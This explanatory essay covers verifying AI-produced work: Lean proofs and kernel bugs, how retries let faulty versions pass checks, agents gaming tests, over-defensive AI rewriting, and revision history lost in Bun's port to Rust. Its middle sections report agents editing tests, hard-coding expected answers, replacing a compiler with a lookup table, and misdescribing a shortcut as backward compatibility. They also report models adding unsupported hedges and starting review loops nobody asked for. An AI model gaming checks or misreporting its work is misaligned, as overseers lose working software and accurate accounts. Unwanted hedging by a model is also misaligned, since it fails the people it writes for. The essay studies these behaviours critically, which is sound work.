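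A different trick is to declare a convenient statement as an axiom in a Lean file and then derive the theorem from it. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier lemmas. According to the Lean Language Reference, three standard axioms are harmless. An entry called `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. The list for the lift theorem would show nothing unusual, because the edit added no axioms.

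A *sanity lemma* is a small theorem that would fail if a definition had lost its meaning. For the lift, the obvious one is `Reachable initial`, which nobody can prove after the edit. The engineers could also prove that a moving lift with open doors is not `Safe`, and that the lift can reach the top floor, which would fail if `Next` no longer allowed any steps. These lemmas take minutes to write and keep working through later revisions, as long as agents are not allowed to delete or change them.

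For important results, a second person can use the written claim to restate the theorem independently, then check whether the proof also establishes that version. A committee of five physicists did something similar for OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force. Their paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

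All this takes far less reading than checking the proofs would. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about the security of the messaging app Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or 0.4% of the total, but that is still a lot to read. Buzzard notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. For a recent AI proof that classifies the finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He writes that the strongest evidence for these definitions is that the theorem has a proof. A mistake in one group's definition would probably make the theorem false, so the proof is reasonable evidence against that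 kind of mistake, but not against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Some researchers now tell readers which parts they checked. AI wrote the Lean proofs for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026). Its author checked the main definitions and statements and published a list of differences between the formal and written versions. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) warns that its definitions are a possible source of error, because its author knew of no established library that covers the subject.

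### Errors in the checker

The kernel is also a program, and it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days later. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

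The bug also affected Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Nanoda, an independently written kernel, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. The Lean Language Reference describes another false proof that Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted. An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an agent that tries thousands of variations until the checker accepts one might. The manual therefore groups unreviewed AI proofs with possibly malicious ones. After a bug is fixed, anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel, which takes much less work than having mathematicians referee them again.

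### When the written and formal proofs differ

AI has made it easy to translate a written proof into a formal one, and many authors now do this. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators formalised a major theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of Lean. Such a translation is a revision of the proof, and it can change the argument even when nobody asked for a change.

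In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A reader who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written one would have been mistaken.

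Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. To control *m* derivatives of one function, a lemma in the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, which makes it weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not say that the paper's lemma is wrong. But a mathematician who cites the stronger lemma is relying on a result that Lean has not checked.

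Such differences do not always matter. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare Anthropic's formal proof with the papers behind it. The final theorem was stated correctly, including the condition that excludes zeros. Many intermediate results differed from the published ones, often because they covered only the special case that the proof needed. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error.

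A bigger problem is that a formal proof can leave out the main result. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and Buzzard estimates on Xena that for about 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered the whole result.

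### The Unique Games Conjecture

The same release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. A unique game consists of variables, each with *k* possible values, and constraints that each link two variables so that the value of either one determines the other. In some games, an assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints, at least a share 1 − ε. In others, no assignment satisfies more than a small share δ. The conjecture is that for any positive ε and δ, however small, there is a *k* for which telling these two kinds of game apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

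OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, and *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists the main result as formalised. A reader who wants to know whether the conjecture is true can therefore concentrate on the statement and its definitions. Without the Lean proof, referees would have had to follow every step of a very unusual construction before anyone could rely on the theorem.

Those definitions still need checking. A proof of NP-hardness translates instances of a known hard problem into unique games, and the translation must run in polynomial time, which roughly means fast. If a formal definition left out that requirement, the translation could solve the hard problem by trying every possibility, then output one of two ready-made games depending on the answer. The theorem would look the same but be almost trivial to prove. This flaw is hypothetical, but a reader can rule it out only by checking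 the definition of NP-hardness in the Lean code.

The Lean proof does little to help people understand why the conjecture is true. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. He quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what a central part of the construction achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims throughout the paper. She also found many citations irrelevant or confusing, a fault that a kernel cannot detect.

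The paper also contains related results about how closely computers can approximate answers to other problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, marks whole families, which can contain several papers, as having a Lean proof. Readers therefore can't tell from this family's mark which of the related results Lean has checked.

Mathematicians can now rewrite the paper for human readers without putting the theorem at risk, because the Lean proof does not change. Xie has started by describing the proof's main new device, a code with a noise test, in a few sentences. Such explanations can contain mistakes, and Lean will not check them.

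## What happens when work can be revised until it passes review?

When a test or a reviewer rejects a revision, an AI model can produce another version in minutes. Repeated attempts do little harm in Lean, whose kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof. Test suites, AI reviewers and people accept faulty work more often, and each new version gives them another chance to do so.

### The arithmetic of trying again

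Suppose that a check wrongly accepts a faulty version with probability *f*, and that someone submits *k* faulty versions whose chances are independent. The check rejects them all with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so at least one gets through with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

For *f* = 2%, this is 2% for one version, 18% for ten and about 64% for fifty, even though the check is equally strict for every version.

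In practice some versions are correct, and the process can end when one of those passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the formula for this case. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and *b* the probability that it is faulty and passes. Retrying until something passes takes 1/(*a* + *b*) attempts on average, and the accepted version is faulty with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). The table assumes a check that passes every correct version and 2% of the faulty ones. The last column adds an equally good second check that makes its errors independently of the first.

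| Attempts that are correct | Average number of attempts | Accepted versions that are faulty | The same with two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 15% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 34 | 66% | 4% |

A check can be reliable on easy tasks and poor on hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this with short programming problems. They let models retry until their code passed a limited test suite, then tested that code with a more thorough one. When they penalized each false pass, the best number of attempts was often under ten, and for weak models it could be zero. Those models are long out of date, but the same calculation still applies.

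A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts are not independent. In an extreme case, the model always makes a mistake that the check can't detect on 2% of tasks, and the check catches every mistake on the others. The check still accepts 2% of faulty versions on average, but the chance of a false pass after fifty attempts is 2%, rather than the 64% it would be if attempts were independent. A second check that misses the same mistakes would not reduce that chance. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models checking this way, giving each case its own false-acceptance rate. The worst cases are those where the author model tends to make errors that the checker tends to miss.

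Feedback can make false passes more likely, because a model that learns why a check rejected its last version can use the information in two ways. Suppose somebody adds a test for the shortened sensor function that averages readings. The test supplies the readings 4, missing, 0 and 2 and expects 2, but the function returns 3. An agent could restore the old condition, which corrects the function for all inputs. It could also add these lines:

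```python
if readings == [4, None, 0, 2]:
    return 2
```

The test passes either way. In the second case, the agent has changed the code only enough to pass the test, and the function still drops zeros everywhere else. Even if a check is reliable on single versions, its false acceptances can add up when a model revises its work in response to the results, according to *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026).

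### How often agents fit code to the tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions, for example by changing an expected count from 2 to 3. They told AI agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by breaking these instructions. With one expected answer altered per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of the short, single-file problems.

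Some agents edited the tests. Others hard-coded the expected answer, or counted how often a test had called a function so that the function could return different results for the same input. In one case, GPT-5 created a type of value that equals any text, and wrote in a comment that this was to satisfy the tests.

Letting models submit several times, with feedback, raised the average pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the rate of shortcuts on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. These rates are not estimates for everyday work, because most real tests can be passed. The models tested date from 2025.

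Later agents also took shortcuts they did not need. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compared 552 pairs of runs, each pair having one run with instructions about valid solutions and one without. The agent took an invalid shortcut in both runs in 282 pairs, only without the instructions in 55, and only with them in 27. The instructions lowered the rate only from 61% to 56%. They had more effect on what the agents wrote about their work. In the 282 pairs where both runs took a shortcut, the share of runs that explicitly recognised it as invalid was 9.7% without the instructions and 26.5% with them.

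A program can also pass its tests and fail in use without any deliberate shortcut. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as they liked, but the researchers hid a second set that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its commands worked separately but not together. The gap also grew with program size, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code.

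In one SpecBench task, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version was a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test by its text and gave a stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score, so it discarded the compiler and returned the table.

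Such exploits were rare in SpecBench. Most of the gap came from incomplete programs whose faults the visible tests did not reveal, though Zhao and colleagues treat all of it as a measure of gaming the tests.

Checks can also withstand deliberate attacks. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents tried to game the checks on 15 of 20 very long software tasks, and none of the attempts earned credit. The attempts used 5 to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so an agent that fails this way can still have enough tokens left to try again.

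In ordinary pull requests, people modify or delete existing tests more often than agents do, while agents more often add new ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises this result from Milanese and colleagues, who compared 6,582 pull requests that involved agents with 3,122 that did not. Many of the modifications and deletions are legitimate, since a test may describe behaviour that nobody wants any more.

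Missing tests may matter more than tampering. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. When a fault is in a line that the tests don't run, *f* is close to 100%, and the first attempt will almost certainly pass.

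Agents' own tests are only a partial check. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database, so a test that uses one can pass even if the program does not work with the real component.

### Rewriting for an imagined reviewer

A model that revises a paper for review has to predict what reviewers will object to. This can lead it to add too many qualifications, whereas ordinary polishing often removes them.

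Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the text would hold up under peer review. They counted the qualifications that nothing in the source paragraph supported. In paragraphs that analyse results, the originals contained 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's versions and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's. Astra also retracted 7.9% of the original claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. When asked only to polish the paragraphs, none of the models added such qualifications.

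In a second experiment, four of the models reviewed each paragraph, revised it to answer their own review, and repeated this twice.

| Model | Claims retracted, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3%, 21.4%, 17.4% | 1.87, 1.61, 1.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3%, 24.3%, 19.1% | 1.42, 1.62, 1.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8%, 14.5%, 10.2% | 0.95, 1.23, 1.10 |
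| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2%, 2.5%, 4.6% | 0.54, 0.64, 0.70 |

Most of the change came in the first round, and Astra restored some claims later. But the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length, so the number of qualifications per paragraph kept rising for all four models. One paper's statement that a network "has better stability properties" became a statement that the authors do not claim this. When three of the models polished the paragraphs three times without any review, they retracted at most 0.6% of the claims.

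Some of the weakening of claims was justified. Two doctoral students compared Astra's single-round revisions with the full papers. They agreed that Astra had changed 48 claims, and that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The students examined 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

AI reviewers also rewarded the redundant caution. Two models scored Astra's versions on a ten-point scale and gave the review-ready ones, which addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, 1.22 points more than the ones it had only polished. When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the unsupported qualifications from review-ready versions by four writing models, the average score fell by 0.82. Some of that drop may reflect lost content, since the trimmed texts were shorter. Human readers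 found Astra's polished versions easier to read, rating them 5.75 out of 7 and the review-ready ones 5.05, though there were only four readers. Revising a paper until it passes AI review may therefore make it harder for people to read.

An agent can start a loop of review and revision that the user didn't request. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) describes an agent that, while writing a report, created its own reviewer to list points open to criticism. Telling a model to avoid defensive writing reduces but does not eliminate it. The paper proposes separating review from writing, so that the review identifies what needs clarifying and the writer can expand the text only within set limits.

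### How much AI reviewers catch

A reviewer's usefulness depends on its *recall*, the share of faulty versions it rejects, and its *false alarms*, the share of correct versions it rejects. Two studies of agents report both. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested an AI model as the final check on retail tasks and, in a small pilot, on airline tasks. *AgentProofBench* (2026) used web tasks to compare direct AI judgments with checking programs written by a model.

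| Reviewer | Faulty results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Final AI check, retail tasks | 61% | 17% |
| Final AI check, airline tasks | 61% | 41% |
| AI judgment, web tasks | 68.3% | 1.4% |
| AI-written checking programs, web tasks | 96.5% | 22.2% |

The retail check helped but was far from sufficient, reducing the share of faulty results from 60% to 42% (54 of the 130 it accepted). Its recall of 61% means *f* is 39%, so if this reviewer checked three independent faulty versions, there would be a 77% chance of at least one passing. With the checking programs, that chance would be about 10%.

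The checking programs' false alarms may be easier to deal with than they look. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 88 to 96% of false rejections came from AI-written checkers that rejected every case they received. Running a new checker on one version known to be correct exposes this fault immediately.

Reviewers miss more shortcuts in larger pieces of work. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for shortcuts in agents' transcripts. The models detected 86 to 89% of the shortcuts in short problems, but only 42 to 65% in projects with many files. In one missed case, an agent was asked to stop a program from relying on outdated option names. The altered test still expected an outdated name, so the agent kept giving those names priority. It described this as backward compatibility, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

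An author's account of its work can mislead even a strong reviewer. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) tested this with agents that generate video clips. A large AI judge wrongly accepted 25% of 36 failed clips when it read an ordinary record of the agent's work, and 69% when the record also contained a weaker checker's verdicts. Further rounds of repair could not fix the accepted clips, because only rejected clips were sent back. The repair process therefore succeeded for only 31% of the clips. Video clips differ greatly from code and proofs, but the same remedy is easy to apply to them. Reviewers can be given the old and new versions without the author's explanation.

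A fresh session does not remove shared blind spots, which also limited the paired reviewers in the port of Bun. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that repeated independent checks of one answer reduce the error rate, but notes that repeated agreement from an AI judge does not establish that the judge is sound.

### The load on human reviewers

Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms found that code reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents. Submission counts at scientific conferences show how much more people are being asked to read. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. STOC's public list has 1,665. *Explaining the New Policies*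 also reports that submissions rose by 50% and 66% at two related conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

Submissions include new work as well as revised papers, and AI may not explain all of the growth. The STOC organisers blame AI for part of the problem, because authors can now produce papers on important questions without understanding them. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, although outside reviewers do some of the work.

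STOC responded with experimental rules. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, and the papers are public and carry their authors' names. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI, and allows the committee to reject a badly explained paper without a full review. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work on camera. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* permit AI help with the slides but not an AI presenter, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

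Other organisations have also limited submissions. ICLR allows 20 papers per author for 2027, and one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. The *2027 Author Guidelines* of the computer-vision conference CVPR allow 25 papers per author, only one of which may have no author qualified to review for the conference in return. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, has capped individual submissions too. FOCS, STOC's sister conference, has not settled on its changes. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting opinions through the *FOCS community survey* until January 4, 2027.

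### Remedies and their costs

A *held-out check* is one the author cannot see or revise against, like the second set of tests in SpecBench. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, successful shortcuts fell to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and avoided most of that loss, but agents could still hard-code answers. Somebody has to write the second set of tests, and it stops being independent once anyone uses its results to guide the next attempt.

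Publishing more demanding tests is not a reliable substitute. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

AI review of papers has the same problem. In 2026, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini so that they could correct mistakes before submitting. For 2027, the conference is exploring AI tools for both authors and reviewers. Such feedback can remove real errors, but if reviewers use the same tool as authors, they will learn little from it because authors will already have dealt with whatever it detects.

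A limit on attempts needs no new tests. If each faulty version has a 2% chance of passing (*f* = 2%), five independent faulty versions have just under a 10% chance of producing a false pass. But a limit also prevents some honest work from being finished, such as the tasks that agents in ImpossibleBench solved only after feedback. The limit works better if the agent can stop and report a problem. When Zhong and colleagues offered this option, GPT-5's rate of shortcuts on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. For conferences, a cap on submissions reduces the number of papers that arrive at once, but an author can still revise a rejected paper and send it to the next conference. A cap also turns away good work by productive researchers, and a limit of one paper is hardest on newcomers.

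Authors could also disclose how many versions they discarded and why. A reviewer who knows there were fifty attempts can apply a stricter check. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, *f* would have to be about 0.1%. With a list of discarded versions, the user in the compiler example would have found the genuine compiler. However, the record would be long and few people will want to read it, and an author can leave out embarrassing attempts unless the software keeps the record automatically.

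Requiring authors to explain their work puts most of the extra work on the authors. Watching every STOC video once would take 555 to 833 hours, but reviewers do not have to watch them. A good talk is evidence that the author understands the paper, and revising the text again with a model cannot provide that evidence. The talk is weaker evidence that the paper is correct, since people can confidently explain a wrong proof. The rule may also penalise good researchers who speak poorly. STOC will send out its decisions on February 1, 2027.

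## What is lost when the revision history is lost?

Programmers often use version-control history to find the change that caused a fault. They start with an old version that works and a new one that doesn't, test the version halfway between, and continue in the half that must contain the change. Git automates this search with `git bisect`. Each test halves the number of commits left to check, so a search among *n* commits takes about log₂ *n* tests, rounded up. For the 6,502 commits of the Bun port (not counting merges), that is 13 tests. Testing the commits one by one would take about 3,250 tests on average.

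A revision history also helps people learn why a line of code exists. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line, and a good commit message gives the reason for the change or points to a discussion of it. The history also shows who made the change, so people know whom to ask about it. A complete enough history can serve as an *audit trail*, from which an outsider can reconstruct who changed what, when and why.

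### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

In a 2006 clean-up, a maintainer at Debian, a widely used version of Linux, disabled two lines in its copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs use. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) reports that a user had run a memory-checking tool that April, and that it found OpenSSL's random number generator reading memory before anything had been written there, which is usually a bug.

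Both lines read `MD_Update(&m, buf, j);` and mixed the contents of `buf` into the generator's state. They stood in different functions.

| Function containing the line | What `buf` holds | Effect of removing the line |
|---|---|---|
| `ssleay_rand_bytes` | Leftover data in the memory that will receive the output | Hardly any |
| `ssleay_rand_add` | New randomness for the generator | The generator never receives the randomness |

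According to a comment on the blog Financial Cryptography (2008), the bug report concerned only the harmless line, which OpenSSL's developers had already marked to be left out when using such tools. The maintainer extended the fix to the other line because it looked the same. After that, almost the only thing that varied between keys was the number that Linux gives each running program, which by default was at most 32,768. Anyone could generate all the possible keys of a given type and size and compare them with a server's public key. Debian disclosed the flaw on May 13, 2008, in an advisory by Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*.

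The maintainer had asked OpenSSL's developers about the lines. One developer replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008) suggests that the developer may have thought the question was about a version used only for debugging, not one that would end up on millions of machines.

A better history would have prevented the error only if someone had recorded the second line's purpose and the maintainer had looked it up. A comment beside the line would have been more reliable, as would a test that gave the generator two different inputs and checked that its outputs differed. The history was more useful after the error, because Debian's public records showed exactly which revision disabled the lines and therefore which packages could have produced weak keys. An agent clearing a tool's warnings from a large program may face the same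 choice as the maintainer hundreds of times.

### What no record holds

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that documentation can't replace the people who wrote a program, because they have what he called a *theory* of it. They can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, say why each part is the way it is, and judge how a new requirement would fit in.

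Naur's main example was a team that took over a compiler from another group, with the full code, thorough documentation and the original group's advice. When the new team proposed extensions, the original group often saw at once that the proposals made no use of facilities the compiler already had and would have spoiled its design. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought a new team would often do better to write a new program than to revive the old one from its text.

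This is partly an argument for rewriting, since people build a new theory of a program when they write it again. They may not build one when an AI model does the writing. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students each add two features to an unfamiliar web application, the first without AI and the second with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The students then answered questions about the existing code.

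With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in 50.7% less time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores did not improve, averaging 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. One student pasted in Copilot's first answer, passed all 13 tests and scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension. Some of the questions asked what would happen if somebody removed a block of code, which Debian's maintainer had needed to know. The students earned 57% of the points on these questions without Copilot and 50% with it, but this difference was not significant either.

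All the students worked without Copilot first, so practice may explain part of the gain in speed. Practice should also have raised the second comprehension score, but that score didn't rise. Still, 15 students are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and they were adding features to old code, not refactoring it. Among students using Copilot, those who understood the code better went back to read it an average of 10.8 times after writing, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Rereading may have helped them learn, or students who already understood more may have been more inclined to check.

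Bun's port preserved more of the team's understanding of the code than most rewrites would, because the Rust files kept the architecture of the Zig files. But agents also made new decisions during the port, and the team depended on the record to understand those.

### Bun's million-line commit

Sumner merged the port with a *squash merge*, which added its long series of commits to the main history as a single commit. Danjou describes the consequences in *Bun shipped 1M lines in nine days*. Searching the main branch for the cause of a fault now ends at one commit that adds more than a million lines. Undoing that commit would undo the whole port. `git blame` also shows that commit for every line of Rust that nobody has changed since.

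The main branch still contains every commit from before the port from Zig to Rust, and *Buz*, an experimental fork of the Zig version, shows 15,549 commits. A developer who wonders about a line of Rust can open the matching Zig file in the last version before the merge and run `git blame` there. This works because the agents translated file by file; a rewrite with a new architecture might have no matching files. The Zig history also contains no reasons for choices the agents made themselves, such as the placeholder value of 64 that later crashed some users' builds.

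Much smaller revisions can also obscure where a line came from. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that tracing a line can wrongly lead to a commit that only reformatted the code. Git can skip such commits if a developer lists them, but it can't trace lines back through a translation that changed every one of them.

The most detailed study of what the squash merge left out is *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (2026), which the GitHub user michaellady produced with five AI research agents. The study, dated two days after the merge, found that agents had worked on 32 sub-branches and that 49 commits on the main line of the pull request's branch reverted earlier work. None of this appears in the history of Bun's main branch.

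Published counts of the port's commits differ, mostly for harmless reasons. The figure of 5,512 from michaellady counts only commits on the branch's main line. Sumner gives 6,778 commits in all and 6,502 without merges, which implies 276 merges. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, a separate study of the branch, also counted 276 merges, but its total was slightly lower, at 6,755.

Agents may also have lost some of each other's work. When two people change the same line, Git normally stops and asks someone to choose. According to michaellady, the port's workflows used `git pull -X ours`, which automatically keeps the version of whoever is pulling in the other's changes. In this invented example, one agent has corrected a time limit while another has renamed the setting:

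```
Original:                timeout = 30
First agent (shared):    timeout = 60
Second agent (pulling):  timeout_seconds = 30
Result:                  timeout_seconds = 30
```

The correction is gone, and Git reports no conflict. On the branch, a developer could find the loss by repeating the merge from its two parent commits, but the squash commit doesn't record those parents. The analysis shows that the agents used this setting but gives no example of an edit they lost this way.

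Responsibility is also harder to trace. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* separates people from agents by the time zone of each commit. On the branch, 6,667 commits carry a server's time zone, and 88 carry that of the US West Coast, where Sumner works. The analysis treats those 88 as his own decisions, which is a reasonable guess, though he could also have committed changes from the server. Accounts of the approval also conflict. Danjou writes that reviewers "clicked approve", while michaellady found no approving review by a person.

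### The deleted notes

During the port, the agents kept notes on their decisions and on known faults. In one file, they listed 26 places where the Rust code behaved differently from the Zig original, and rated four of them high-risk. In another, they listed 23 places where the compiler had produced faulty machine code. Rust's compiler assumes that while a function has exclusive access to some data, nothing else changes it. Bun broke that assumption when it called a user's JavaScript, which could call back into Bun and change the same data. In one case, a loop meant to wait for a condition checked it once and then ran forever.

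Shortly before the merge, a commit removed these files, along with the porting guide, the table of lifetimes and three others. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* also dates the removal of internal porting notes to May 13, the day before the merge. A squash commit records only the net change to the main branch, so a file added and then deleted on the merged branch does not appear in it.

The evidence doesn't support reading the deletion as concealment. The analysis covered two of the four high-risk faults, and both were fixed in the merged code, so the team had evidently used the list to guide repairs. According to the analysis, the team had also fixed 22 of the 23 compiler faults, leaving one in the code that reads encrypted connections.

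The analysis contains errors. One passage puts a security update eight days after the merge, which is impossible because the analysis was written two days after the merge. An earlier version included the false accusation that the team had never made a general fix for the compiler faults. The correction cites the commit that merged this fix into the port's branch on May 11. That commit is missing from the main history, so the date of the fix would have been harder to show from the main branch alone. The analysis's central findings are better supported, since Danjou independently describes the squash merge and *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* does the same for the removal of the notes.

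In June the Bun team removed about 18,000 lines of comments that referred to the Zig original, including notes on where the two versions differed. Sumner (2026) explains in *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* that Bun is now a standalone Rust program and that its comments should read that way. The team had first reviewed 2,327 markers for unfinished work, made about 495 real fixes, and kept 101 markers with written plans for the remaining problems.

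Some comments about Zig explained code that looked wrong. An automated reviewer of the June change warned that one function didn't count every user of a shared pool of threads, so Bun might free the pool too early. According to the comment beside the code, the Zig version had the same fault, which had been copied into the port deliberately. Without the reference to Zig, a later reader can't tell a copied mistake from a new one. These comments are easier to recover than the deleted notes, because they were on the main branch for three weeks and remain in its history.

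### How much the missing commits would help

Many of the missing commits would be useless for `git bisect`, since developers can't test a version that doesn't compile. Sumner had banned the compiler while the agents translated, and the build servers first tested the port on May 8. The daily counts in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* put 4,568 of the 6,755 commits before that day.

Searching the other 2,187 commits would take only 12 tests, but it would find only faults that agents introduced after May 8. A mistake from the original translation was already in the first version that ran, so `git bisect` could only narrow it down to the more than 4,500 commits between the last Zig version, which worked, and the first testable Rust version, which didn't. Several of Bun's known regressions probably came from the original translation, including the code that vanished along with its assertion.

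A developer can still read commits that don't compile. Sumner's account of the port links several errors to the commits that fixed them, and the commit messages record which review found the problem. For faults that agents introduced later, the branch is also easier to search than Danjou suggests. He estimates that searching it is about four orders of magnitude slower than searching the main branch, because each candidate has to be rebuilt. But a search on the main branch also rebuilds each candidate, and the branch adds only about a dozen candidates.

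The branch history survives for now. GitHub keeps a reference to the last commit of each pull request, and michaellady used it to recover the branch and republish the deleted notes. An ordinary copy of the repository doesn't include that reference, so most copies of Bun lack the branch. If GitHub or Bun's owners removed the reference, researchers would depend on the few people who had downloaded the branch.

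Teams also have reasons not to publish every step. *Bun's problem may be developing in the open* (2026) argues that outsiders treat an experimental branch as an announcement and a bad intermediate result as proof of failure, so maintainers learn to hide unfinished work. A rule requiring every project to keep every commit public could lead developers to do more work in private.

### Keeping the commits and the reasons

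A team can keep the full history and still have a readable main branch, because an ordinary merge commit links to both lines of development. Git can show the whole merged branch as one entry. It can also search the main branch for a fault first, and look inside a merge only if the fault came from there.

Squashing a small pull request does little harm, because its unfinished commits are rarely worth keeping and the combined commit has passed the tests. But pbonzini (2023), in *Rust code review and netdev*, calls squash merging a bad habit that causes trouble once a project is large enough that developers need to search for regressions.

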